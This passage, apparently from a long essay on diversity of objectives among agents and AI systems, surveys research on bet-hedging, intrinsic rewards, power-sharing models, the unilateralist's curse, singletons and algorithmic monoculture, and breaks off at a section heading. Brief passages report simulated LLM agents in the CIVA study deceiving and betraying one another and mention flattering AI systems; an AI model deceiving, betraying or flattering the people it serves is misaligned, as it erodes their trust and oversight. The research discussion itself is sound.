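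In another simulation, each fact had a 2% chance of changing in every round. When membership was fixed, the code improved for a while but then became no more accurate than guessing, because everyone agreed and nobody noticed the changes. When each person had a 10% chance of being replaced in each round, the code stayed moderately accurate. Recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they sometimes knew something different. However, when people were slow to learn from the code, more replacement made the code less accurate in the early rounds.

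The right amount of exploration also depends on whether reliable or exceptional results matter more. March notes that several independent projects will probably do worse on average than one coordinated effort, but their results will vary more. This variation is a disadvantage for a city that needs a reliable water supply, but it may help a firm competing with many others to be first with an invention.

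### Why one objective is enough

None of these cases requires agents to want different things. A farmer who owned the seeds and wanted her stock to grow over the long run would sprout 42% of them and keep the rest in the ground. In March's simulations, people hold different beliefs, but March judges everyone by how well their beliefs match the same facts. The salmon populations do not share an aim, but Schindler and colleagues measured the benefit as a steady supply of fish, which one fishery manager could want and plan for.

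A shared objective may even make variety easier to maintain. If each seed maximised only its own expected offspring, every seed would sprout, because sprouting yields 2.05 on average and waiting yields 0.9, and the population would die out. Dormancy makes sense only because it helps the population survive. Similarly, March's slow learners supply most of the new knowledge, but fast learners benefit more until everyone agrees, so people who care only about their own knowledge have no reason to learn slowly. Agents who all want the organisation to succeed could divide the roles.

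A single agent will choose this variety only if its objective concerns the whole population and favours long-run growth or survival over the highest average. It must also recognise the danger, because a farmer who has never heard of drought will plant all the seed. Even an agent that understands the danger may drift towards exploitation, as March's organisations do. Its designer might therefore reserve part of its budget for untried methods, which changes how the agent pursues its objective but not the objective itself.

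All these strategies would share any mistake in the objective, so for that risk r is 1 and adding strategies doesn't reduce the variance. The insurance argument therefore supports varied strategies, but it doesn't yet give a reason to vary objectives.

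## Deciding whether agents should have different objectives

A designer who is certain of her goal may still have reason to give her agents a different one, because an agent with a poor memory or little foresight can sometimes serve her goal better by pursuing something else.

### Serving one goal by pursuing another

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, simulated a bird on a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm sat at the end of one corridor, and when the bird ate it, another appeared at the end of one of the other two. The designer wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible. In one experiment, the bird could see a worm only when standing on it, and couldn't remember which corridors it had already searched.

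| The bird's reward | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None, so the bird moves at random | 6.0 |
| Eating worms | 0.009 |
| Mostly doing what it hasn't done recently, and a little for eating | 74.5 |
| Eating worms, for a bird that tracks where it has searched | 115.3 |

The bird that shared the designer's goal did far worse than one that moved at random, presumably because it kept acting on mistaken beliefs about where the worms were. A bird that preferred novelty visited the corridors in turn, which made up for most of what it lacked.

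The best substitute goal depends on the agent's weakness. In another experiment, the bird couldn't tell apart two places inside a dark room. With a reward that penalised it for being where its predictions were poor, it took the long way round and ate more than six times as many worms as a bird rewarded only for eating them. So a designer with one goal may have good reason to give different objectives to agents with different limitations.

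This reason weakens as agents become more capable. When the bird could see everything but planned only a few steps ahead, a designed reward sometimes helped as much as planning two steps further. It stopped helping once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, because that was enough to reach any worm. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never gains from a goal that differs from its designer's. If a bird that wanted novelty later acquired a memory, it would still want novelty, and its reward would then be an ordinary proxy with the usual dangers.

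Finding a good substitute also takes a lot of computation. The first work on the problem tested every reward in a set of candidates, which *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* says does not scale. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), Sorg, Lewis and Singh instead improve the reward gradually while the agent is running. Both methods measure the results against the designer's original goal, so she still needs it. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes the opposite situation, in which the designer is the limited party and the agent's reward differs from her goal because she made a mistake. Someone who looks only at the reward can't tell whether it differs from the goal deliberately or by mistake.

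*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) tests a search method that ignores the goal, using neural networks evolved to steer a robot through a maze. The usual method keeps the networks that finish closest to the goal, but it gets stuck in mazes with dead ends near the goal, where reaching the goal can require first moving away from it. "Novelty search" instead keeps the networks that finish somewhere new. On the harder of two mazes, it succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 for the usual method and 4 when networks were selected at random.

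The maze's outer walls contributed a lot to this result. With two of them removed, the robot could find endless new places outside, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for the usual method. Although the search ignored the objective, Lehman and Stanley still considered it when they chose to measure novelty by the robot's final position and checked whether it had reached the goal. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that natural evolution, technology, mathematics and art have all advanced without one fixed goal. But nobody had asked for those results in advance, so they are better evidence that undirected search finds something valuable than that it finds what a designer wants.

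Scientists may also serve a common goal better by wanting different things. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists who always follow the better-supported theory. *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”* recounts his example, in which the evidence begins to favor Lavoisier's theory of burning over the old one around noon on 23 April 1787, and every rational chemist switches at once. The community would do better if some chemists worked on each theory.

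Suppose a hundred chemists think theory A is 60% likely to be right and theory B 40%. If a theory is right, n chemists working on it will establish it with probability n/(n + 25). If all of them work on A, their chance of success is 0.6 × 100/125, or 48%. If 58 work on A and 42 on B, their chance is 67%.

Ambition can produce nearly the same division. Suppose each chemist wants credit, and those who worked on the successful theory share it equally. If everyone works on A, each can expect 0.0048 of the credit, but the first to move to B can expect 0.015. Chemists will keep moving until neither theory offers more, which happens with 65 on A and 35 on B. The chance of success is then 66.7%. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* notes that grants, prizes and prestige lead scientists to spread their efforts without anyone planning it.

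These chemists do have different objectives, since each wants the credit for herself. But *The epistemic significance of diversity* (2019) points out that Kitcher means a diversity of theories or methods for a common problem. A hundred chemists who cared only about the truth and could see what the others were doing could agree to divide 58 to 42. Ambition substitutes for that agreement, but it may also lead people to hide their results from one another.

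### Insurance against a mistaken goal

If the designer isn't certain of her goal, giving agents different objectives can offer a protection that different strategies can't. In the earlier example, a person had 100 units to divide between two goods, valued at ln a + ln b, and an agent that counted only a was disastrous. If two agents instead get 50 units each, and one counts only a while the other counts only b, they produce 50 units of each good. That is the best possible division, even though each agent's objective is badly incomplete.

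This works only if neither agent can take the other's units and their objectives omit different goods. If each objective omitted one of the two goods at random, both would omit the same one half the time. Objectives written by the same people, or learned from the same texts, could share omissions even more often.

The benefit is smaller when an objective is simply worthless. Suppose each of ten candidate objectives has an independent 10% chance of being worthless and otherwise achieves all the value of the resources it controls. We can expect 90% of the possible value whether we give one objective the whole world or give each a tenth of it. Dividing the world lowers the chance of losing everything from one in ten to one in ten billion, but it also lowers the chance of losing nothing from 90% to 35%.

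The case for splitting the world's resources among different objectives depends on how value grows with resources. Someone who thinks the first few galaxies devoted to an objective matter most should want to split them, while someone who thinks every galaxy matters equally should be indifferent. If a good future needs most of the world's resources to serve one objective, splitting them could make things worse.

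The comparison with bet-hedging in plants is also weaker than it looks. When a drought kills the seeds that have sprouted, those still dormant survive and replenish the population, so survival shows which strategy worked. There is no similar test of which values are right, since groups that grow faster than others may simply care more about growth.

Agents with different objectives can protect one another more directly by blocking each other's mistakes. *Meet the Players* repeats an example from the economist Robin Hanson about a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when it turns suicidal. To live 83 years, she needs about a thousand safe months in a row. If the monthly risk is one in a thousand, she has a 37% chance of surviving that long. If her mind had two independent parts, and both had to turn suicidal in the same month before she acted, her chance would be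 99.9%. The second part protects her only because it can veto the first, and without that veto it would just be another source of danger.

### Valuing variety for itself

Even someone who knew which values were right, and so needed no insurance against being wrong, might still want other people to hold different ones. In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks us to imagine a planet on the far side of the galaxy that we will never see or affect. He thinks most of us would hope that it has life beyond microbes, and that some of its inhabitants make art, tell jokes, and disagree about what matters. We can't be hoping for any benefit to ourselves, because the planet can't affect us, and he doesn't think the variety is good only because it would make the inhabitants happier. He admits that he has not argued for this view, only described it vividly to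 readers who may already hold it.

Schwitzgebel contrasts this with the practical reasons that Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen give for moral diversity. People who care intensely about different things achieve a wider range of goals together. Unusual moral visions are usually mistaken, but a few, such as the early opposition to slavery, turn out to be advances. And people do better with values that suit their temperaments.

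A reader objects that moral correctness should come before diversity. If it is wrong to divert a runaway trolley from several people towards one, we can hardly prefer a world in which some people do it and others don't. Schwitzgebel partly anticipates this objection in his post, saying that ethics is full of dilemmas with no best answer and that people's ethical values are mixed up with the rest of their lives. He also doesn't welcome Nazis, and he hopes the planet's disagreements stop short of genocide. But somebody has to decide where reasonable disagreement ends, and people with different values will decide differently.

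Baum and Owe (2022), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, try to isolate the value of variety with a thought experiment in which the universe is about to end and only a capsule holding three objects will survive. They would rather send a cup, a ball and a shoe than three cups, even though nobody will ever see the objects. They would still choose three different kinds of object over three of the same kind if they knew nothing else about them. They are less sure about bad things, but they tentatively think that if the capsule had to hold three people in agony, it would be better for all three to suffer the same kind of pain.

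To find out how much variety matters, they imagine a genie who can rearrange the whole cosmos in the best possible way. If one arrangement of atoms produces the most well-being, the genie could repeat it everywhere, which would eliminate nearly all variety. One of the two would accept that and use variety only to break ties. The other would give up only a little well-being for more variety. Both think variety is a weak value compared with others.

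A varied world could be better than a uniform one and still end sooner, so none of this shows that variety makes survival more likely. It also doesn't rule out a single utility function, since the function could include a term for variety. But if that term measured variety of values and every agent adopted the function as its goal, they would all have the same values, and the world would score badly on that term. Such a function makes more sense as a scale for judging worlds than as a goal for everyone in them.

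### Better reflection and moral trade

People with different values can also help each other think. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* points out that someone who seized power alone might be surrounded by yes-men. A few dozen equals who disagreed with him could challenge his views, provided they talked to one another instead of retreating to their own friends and flattering AI systems. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from increasing the number of powerful people from one to between 10 and 100.

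A larger group is more likely to include someone who holds a rare view with an important insight. But one curious person could also find such insights by telling AI systems to make the best case for every known set of values and to invent millions more. Forethought guesses that between one person in ten and one in 10,000 would do this, so a group larger than about 10,000 would add little. Such a person explores other people's values without adopting them, so this is again diversity of strategy rather than of objectives.

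The gains from trade between agents with different objectives are harder to replace. In its earlier essay on moral convergence, Forethought imagines that most people want a pleasant, familiar society in our own galaxy, while a minority wants as much well-being as possible anywhere. Suppose our galaxy contains 1% of all reachable resources. If each group owns half of everything, each can achieve half of what it wants. If they trade so that the majority gets all of our galaxy and the minority gets the rest, the majority achieves 100% of what it wants and the minority 99%. Two groups with identical values would gain nothing from this trade.

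Groups with different values could also share the same resources. People who care only about bliss and people who care only about wisdom might build a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Similar values can make this harder. Two groups that both want to fill the world with worship, but of different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Sharing also looks difficult when two groups value each extra galaxy as much as the last and each needs it for something very specific.

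Differences in objectives also create opportunities for threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals can threaten to mistreat them unless someone who does care gives in to their demands. If people spent 1% of the world's resources on carrying out threats, and each unit did 100 times as much harm as a well-spent unit does good, the harm would slightly outweigh the benefit from the other 99%. Forethought is unsure whether any legal system that reliably prevented threats would be stable and acceptable to everyone. Majority voting could also block good trades by banning something that a minority values highly and the rest merely dislike.

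### How many people should hold power

Forethought's more recent post combines the chance of finding someone with the right values with the chance that others will trade with them. Its model has three types of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" have the right values and use their resources to promote them. "Rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible. "Easygoers" are content with a good society nearby. After an auction, the easygoers own the nearby galaxies, and the bodhisattvas and rivals divide the cheap, distant ones equally. With B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the future has B/(B + R) of its possible value.

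We can calculate the average result for N powerholders if each is independently a bodhisattva with probability p or a rival with probability q. The chance that the group contains neither is (1 − p − q)^N, and the value is then zero. Otherwise, each person who is one or the other has a p/(p + q) chance of being a bodhisattva, so that is the bodhisattvas' average share however many such people there are. This gives

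expected value = p/(p + q) × (1 − (1 − p − q)^N)

Forethought then adds "destroyers", any one of whom reduces the value to zero. If each person is a destroyer with probability d, the part in the outer brackets becomes (1 − d)^N − (1 − p − q − d)^N, which is the chance of having no destroyer and at least one bodhisattva or rival. The next table gives my calculations from the model, with p and q both set to 1 in 10,000.

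| Powerholders | No destroyers | Destroyers at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 26,500 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

Without destroyers, adding people helps almost entirely by making it likely that at least one is a bodhisattva. Once that is likely, adding more people makes the bodhisattvas' share more predictable but doesn't raise its average. With destroyers, the best number of people is about 26,500, which is closely approximated by log(1 + (p + q)/d)/(p + q).

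The best number depends more on how common the right values are than on how common destroyers are. Forethought guesses that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million people are destroyers. Across that range, the best number rises only from about 5,500 to about 49,500. If bodhisattvas and rivals were each a hundred times as common as in the table, it would fall to about 500.

Nobody knows these rates. Forethought estimates p by multiplying guesses for the share of people who would be strongly committed to doing good, the share of those who would reflect in the right way, and the share who would start with the right intuitions. Its estimates range from 1 in 4 to 1 in a million. If rivals were much more common, the expected value would be low for any number of people. With q at 1 in 10 and p still at 1 in 10,000, it never exceeds 0.1%, and fifty people are enough to reach nearly that.

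Even when most people want distant resources for incompatible purposes, they may agree to fund something that everyone values a little. Suppose each person values a unit of spending on her own project at 1 and a unit on a shared project at m. If N people agree to move one unit each from their own projects to the shared one, each person gives up 1 and gets N × m, so everyone gains when N × m exceeds 1. If m is 0.001, that takes more than a thousand people.

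How those people are grouped also matters. Forethought imagines ten people from ten nations who each value copies of themselves at 1, their nation's glory at 0.8 and pure pleasure at 0.11. Together they would fund pleasure, which gives each of them 10 × 0.11 = 1.1, more than the 1 they would get from copies of themselves. Forethought says that with twenty people, two from each nation, each pair would prefer to fund its nation's glory. But glory would then give each person 1.6, and pleasure 2.2. Pairs would prefer glory if there were ten people from five nations, because glory would still give each person 1.6 but pleasure only 1.1.

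Forethought estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10^4 and 10^6, if they differ as much as randomly chosen living people. Its best guess is that the true figure is higher, because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of people who tend to seize it. The models also assume that the right values count every galaxy equally, and Forethought thinks the case for diversity would probably be stronger if each additional galaxy added less value. The assumption that powerholders differ as much as random people is least realistic for small groups, because people who take power together are likely to think alike, and a thousand such people might count as only a few in the formula.

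"The right values" here means those the post's author would endorse after reflection, so a reader with other values would estimate p and q differently. But when p and q are equal, a rival who did the same calculation would get the same best number, so people with different values could still agree on how widely to share power over the future.

The model also seems to count against giving power to everyone, because it assumes that any one person could destroy everything. If one in a million would do so, there would be about 8,000 destroyers among eight billion people, and the expected value would be practically zero. Forethought considers it unlikely that one person could destroy everything, partly because the others could demand reliable commitments before letting anyone leave the solar system.

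### Conflict, races and acting alone

Agents with different objectives may fight even when all of them would prefer peace. *Meet the Players* describes a "Hobbesian trap", in which Alice plans something that would make Bob worse off, Bob considers striking first to prevent it, and Alice then has a reason to strike before he does. Similarly, two laboratories racing to be first with a dangerous technology may both skip a year of safety tests. If they shared an impartial objective, neither would mind losing, but each would still need to be confident that the other had the same objective.

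Agents that share a good objective can still cause harm by misjudging what serves it. Suppose five laboratories each learn how to make a pathogen more contagious and have to decide whether to publish. Publishing would be a mistake. All five want only to protect public health, but each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Differences in objectives make it worse, because some agents may want the harmful result.

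The danger depends on how many agents have to agree before anyone acts.

| Who must approve | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead | Chance that a good act is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

The last column assumes that each agent also has a 10% chance of wrongly opposing a good act. With these numbers, majority voting is sensible for everyday decisions, while requiring unanimity suits irreversible acts. Both rules depend on the agents making independent errors, so varied objectives and beliefs can make a veto more effective, but they can also make it more dangerous to let agents act separately.

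### One authority, one bargain or shared rules

Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, such as a dictator, an AI system or a democratic world government. A singleton could prevent races, wars and reckless acts, and stop anyone from destroying everything. But it would leave no outside power to correct its mistakes, which makes lock-in more likely.

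A single agency can represent more than one set of values. In Forethought's model, a dictator counts as one powerholder, with an expected value of 0.0001 in the example, while a government controlled by 10,000 very different people counts as 10,000 powerholders. A dictator would be a good bet only if most people would come to want the same right things after enough reflection. Forethought was surprised by how many readers of its drafts believed something like this.

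Alternatively, the parties could bargain over a compromise and then all pursue it. This could capture the gains from moral trade and remove the reason to race. However, the terms would favour whoever could do well without a deal. The outcome would also depend on when they bargained. People of ordinary means might now settle for a comfortable life and leave distant galaxies to others. Once they were rich enough to have that life anyway, they might want as many galaxies as they could get.

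A compromise is also a single objective, so it has the same risks as any other. It can omit things that none of the parties thought to ask for, and if everyone adopts it wholeheartedly, nobody will have a reason to object to the omissions.

In 2025, the AI researcher Joel Leibo and colleagues argued against assuming that rational people would eventually agree on one ethics. They treat lasting disagreement as normal and propose managing it with norms that differ between communities, change over time and are not controlled by any single authority. Under their proposal, agents could hold different values as long as they shared some rules.

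*Meet the Players* offers a version based on voluntary cooperation. Alice and Bob make only changes that leave neither worse off by their own standards, and otherwise leave each other alone. Elsewhere, Carol and Dave do the same without knowing that Alice and Bob exist. Nobody has to compare one person's gain with another's, so the arrangement could include minds very unlike ours.

But it takes the starting point as given. If Alice begins with nearly everything, she can veto any change that would leave her worse off. A commenter adds that mutual benefit is not always a good enough reason to accept an offer. Suppose Alice can divide ten tokens and Bob can only accept or refuse. He gains by accepting one token, but if he always does so, nobody will offer him more. The rules also don't protect animals or future people, who can't refuse anything.

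A destroyer won't agree to voluntary rules either, so coexistence still needs someone who can enforce a few rules on everyone. The enforcer could be a singleton with very limited powers that only prevents irreversible harm and keeps agents from taking one another's resources. Its powers would be hard to keep limited, because an enforcer strong enough to stop every destroyer could also impose its own objective. Dividing its power among parties with different objectives would make it harder to impose a single one, but if each party had a veto, they might also fail to stop a destroyer in time.

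## Measuring how alike AI systems are, and whether it does harm

Varied objectives protect people only if the agents that hold them actually differ. Many AI systems learn from similar text, and some are copies of a single model, so a thousand of them may vary far less than one would expect. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar systems.

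Anyone assessing a population of AI systems should first ask in what respect they are alike. If two weather services both correctly forecast rain, their agreement harms nobody. If both miss the same storm, checking the second service doesn't help a ship's captain. Two trading programs may make identical trades even though their objectives differ, with each seeking profit for a different bank.

| Similarity in | What to measure | What to compare it with |
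|---|---|---|
| Answers | How many different ideas or claims appear, and how common each one is | People answering the same question |
| Errors | How often all the systems get the same case wrong | Equally accurate systems that err independently on equally hard questions |
| Objectives | What agents do when their aims would lead them apart | The aims that the designer assigned |

### Similar answers

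*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended questions, drawn from a collection of 26,000 that people had put to a chatbot. Each model answered each question 50 times. The paper compared the answers using an embedding, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Identical texts have a similarity of 1, and unrelated texts are close to 0. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success.

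Their best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Twenty-five models each gave 50 answers, and on a two-dimensional plot the answers formed two main clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver."

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute this account. A two-dimensional chart shows only two of the many dimensions along which answers differ, and in their own test of 15 newer models, those two captured between 25% and 41% of the variation. They also had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. Of the 2,150 answers that Jiang's team shared with them, from a different set of 43 models, 90% mentioned a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving. One answer dominates, so variety is low, but the many rare answers show that the models can already produce other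 metaphors without retraining. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* claims only two "visually prominent regions" in the chart.

A more important objection is that a similarity of 0.8 looks extraordinary because it is compared with answers to unrelated questions, which have a similarity of about 0.11. Answers to the same question are alike even when their ideas differ. A river metaphor and a thief metaphor, for example, are both short English texts about time. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% or 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the ideas were sorted. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61% of all pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat themselves, but much less than the raw score suggests.

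Neither team measured what people would write. "Time is a river" is an ancient metaphor, so people might choose it nearly as often as the models did. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

The wording of the request also affects how similar the answers are. Across twelve topics, the most common idea made up 48% of the answers that could be classified. The share fell to about 35% when the request asked for a poet's startling imagery or told the model to avoid what other models would write. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and more answers were too unclear to classify. An assessor should therefore try several wordings before attributing the similarity to the models.

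Counting claims avoids some of the trouble with similarity scores. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, put 200 requests about each of 155 topics to 27 models. They broke the answers into about 70 million claims, grouped the claims that imply one another, and calculated the effective number of claims:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i. If four claims are equally common, D is 4. If one of them makes up 70% and the others 10% each, D is about 2.6.

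The variety of claims mostly increased over the three years of model releases studied, although not in the Qwen family. Every model still made a narrower range of claims than the first 40 pages of a Google search, and the true gap is probably larger, since 40 pages are a small sample of what a search can find. Claims were more varied when models could consult search results, and less varied in larger models than in smaller ones. On topics specific to one country, the models' knowledge resembled the English Wikipedia more than the local-language edition.

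These results describe the variety within each model's answers. To assess the variety across a population of models, we would have to pool their answers. If two models each have an effective number of 100 claims, the pooled number is 100 when they make the same claims with the same frequencies, and 200 when they have no claims in common.

### Similar errors

Good systems ought to agree on factual questions, so we need to know whether they also make the same mistakes. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. If they err independently, both will be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so their results will match on 68%. If they match on 72.5% instead, they seem to share some weaknesses.

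But some questions are harder than others. Suppose each model gets 95% of the easy half right and 65% of the hard half, for 80% overall. If their errors are independent within each half, their results will match on 90.5% of the easy questions and 54.5% of the hard ones, or 72.5% in total. The difference in difficulty therefore accounts for all of the apparent excess.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) applied this correction to data that earlier researchers had used as evidence of monoculture, including 72 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Allowing for difficulty sharply reduced the excess agreement, and for some pairs of models made it slightly negative.

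This doesn't prove that the models err independently. Nobody knows in advance how hard each question is, so Jo and colleagues estimated it from the models' own answers. A question that every model gets wrong for the same bad reason then counts as hard, which makes similarity hardest to detect when all the models are similar. They showed the problem with 40 programs of one type that predicted people's incomes. The programs looked unrelated when compared only with one another, but adding programs of other types to the comparison showed that the first 40 were alike. OpenAI's language models followed the same pattern.

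Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. An assessor should choose the baseline before seeing the results, include systems built in very different ways, and report whether the conclusion changes under another reasonable baseline.

For the people these systems judge, the chance that every system fails them may matter more than any correlation. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study this chance directly in *Monoculture Robust Learning*. If three banks' models each have a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a sound borrower, and their errors are independent, the probability that all three refuse her is 0.1%. If the banks share one model, or their errors always coincide for any other reason, the probability is 10%.

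Training a model again on the same data can reduce this risk when errors come from random choices during training, because each new version can then fail on different cases. It doesn't help when the data lack something every version needs. Suppose one applicant in a thousand belongs to a group with an unusual but sound financial history. A sample of 1,000 past cases has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, and all models trained on such a sample may then refuse the same good applicants. With 5,000 cases, the chance falls to 0.7%.

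### When a better algorithm gives worse results

The harm from shared errors can outweigh a gain in accuracy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own recruiter, who ranks candidates independently of the other firm's recruiter, or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

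Suppose the candidates are Ada, Bo and Cy, who are worth 10, 1 and 0 to either firm. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume every ranking is either correct or exactly reversed. Recruiters rank the candidates correctly 70% of the time, and the algorithm does so 85% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | If the other firm uses its recruiter | If the other firm uses the algorithm |
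|---|---|---|
| With its own recruiter | 4.84 | 4.35 |
| With the algorithm | 5.85 | 4.75 |

Whatever the other firm does, a firm gets better results with the algorithm. But when both use it, each averages 4.75, less than the 4.84 each would average if both kept their recruiters. The algorithm is wrong half as often as a recruiter, but when it is wrong, neither firm hires Ada. This happens 15% of the time, whereas two independent recruiters are both wrong only 9% of the time.

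Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, however accurate the recruiters are, some more accurate algorithm creates this trap if two conditions hold. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list must be better on average than the second choice on the same list. The firm that hires second must also do better when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking. Both conditions hold in the example.

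The theorem allows for shared algorithms that do no harm. In the example, a shared algorithm that was right more than 87% of the time would do better than two recruiters. The highest total, about 10.2, comes from one firm using the 85% algorithm while the other keeps its recruiter. Two firms that cared only about their joint result would choose that arrangement, so firms need different methods but can share an objective.

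The harm also occurs without a shock such as a new crop disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of a committee hiring two people. Under the first of their conditions, the committee should hire its top choice, then meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates afresh, because taking the runner-up from the first list would repeat any mistakes made in that ranking.

### In defence of monoculture

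Raghavan has since defended monoculture against some of its critics. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) mainly addresses the complaint that a person rejected by one firm's algorithm will be rejected by every other firm too. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will end up without one whether firms share an algorithm or not. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will miss out whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. With a single algorithm, the runner-up at one firm can be the top candidate at the next, whereas a person whom many algorithms all rank second may get no job, because each firm may prefer somebody different.

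A shared algorithm might still shut out a whole social group. According to Hedden and Raghavan, whether it is more likely to do so than a mixture of algorithms depends on what we assume about the algorithms available. If every algorithm puts some group at the bottom, a single algorithm is certain to shut a group out, while a mixture may avoid it. If none is that biased, a single algorithm can't shut out an entire group, but a mixture could do so by accident. They add that discrimination is easier to find and correct when one ranking determines who gets hired.

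The reply about jobs works less well for opportunities without a fixed number of places. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if firms hired everyone above a set score, more people would get jobs when firms used a mixture of algorithms, but they see no reason to think that varied algorithms create jobs. A bank, though, may be able to lend to everyone who passes its threshold. The sound borrower who applies to three banks is then worse off if the banks share a model.

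Hedden and Raghavan also concede that variety has two advantages. Several algorithms together contain more information than one of the same quality. They also give more kinds of candidate a chance, whereas a single algorithm tends to favour familiar kinds, much as March's organisations favour familiar methods. One could combine the algorithms into a single "ensemble" that does at least as well as the mixture, which Hedden and Raghavan count as a more sophisticated monoculture. They leave open whether anyone could build it in practice. Even if someone did, its advantage would come from the differences among the algorithms inside it.

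Sharing has a further drawback when many agents run on one model. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study the harm such a fleet might cause, using its expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst cases. They show that the shared model sets a minimum for this loss, however many agents join the fleet.

Even a weak correlation between agents' losses matters when there are many agents. If any two agents' losses have a correlation of 0.12, someone comparing just those two might not notice it. But by the formula for correlated risks, the average loss across 256 such agents has a standard deviation about 5.6 times as large as it would if they failed independently. Nagaraj and Lee call their paper preliminary and its numerical parameters illustrative, so it doesn't estimate the risk at any real bank. They assume that no review can catch an irreversibly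 harmful action in time, so they recommend limiting dependence on any one model in advance.

### Communities with different values

Researchers have studied similar objectives mostly by telling simulated agents what to value and watching the result. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a community called CIVA with 25 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each day, an agent chose among actions such as working in one of three factories, exploring, giving resources away or attacking another agent. Workers in a factory divided its output equally. Every agent used about one unit of resources a day and dropped out of the community if it had none left. The researchers told the agents to emphasise or disregard one of psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include benevolence, security, power and tradition.

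The population quickly collapsed when the agents disregarded benevolence or security, and stayed low when they emphasised power or stimulation. It boomed briefly when they disregarded tradition, while changes to some other values made almost no difference. In the failing communities, Zhang and colleagues observed agents deceiving and betraying one another.

Next they varied the share of agents that received an instruction, from none to all in steps of a quarter. The community's survival changed abruptly when about a quarter of the agents were told to disregard benevolence, or when about three quarters were told to emphasize power. Five levels are too few to locate a threshold precisely, but an assessor who looked only at the agents' average values could miss it.

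The rules of CIVA make such collapses more likely. At the start, the 25 agents use about 25 units a day, and the three factories can produce at most 25, even at full efficiency. A factory with eight workers runs at about 65% of its capacity. The agents therefore have to live partly off their savings, which last about eight days, and their survival soon depends on whether they help or attack one another. Benevolence might matter much less in a community where resources are plentiful.

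CIVA also doesn't show that varied objectives are safer than uniform ones. Survival tended to improve as benevolence spread through the population, so more agreement on that value was better. This result fits the idea that agents with different aims can coexist if they share a few rules, but Zhang and colleagues didn't compare a community with many aims to one whose members all shared a single good aim.

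Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how varied values shape a group's behaviour. In *Beyond Alignment*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked how varied the values in such groups are to begin with. They told five agents to answer 223 questions from the World Values Survey as people from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand would. They then scored each pair of agents from 0 (identical answers) to 100 (opposite extremes on every question).

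| Group of five | Average score |
|---|---|
| Most common human answers in each country | 44.1 |
| Agents on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most varied of 18 models | 36.1 |
| Agents on Qwen2.5, the least varied | 20.4 |

The real gap may be larger. Random variation alone could produce scores of 7 to 15, so it probably inflated the agents' results. The human score also uses only each country's most common answers, which leaves out all disagreement within countries.

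Xu and colleagues found almost no relationship between how well the agents matched their own countries and how varied the group was (a correlation of −0.12 across the 18 models), so testing agents one at a time is not enough. Running the five agents on different models helped, but the most varied of all 1.9 million possible combinations scored only 1.65 points above the best single model, which closes about a fifth of the gap. The agents' answers became more alike when they could see one another's. In an exercise on dividing a public budget, groups with more varied values covered a wider range of priorities.

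### Whether agents hold the values they are given

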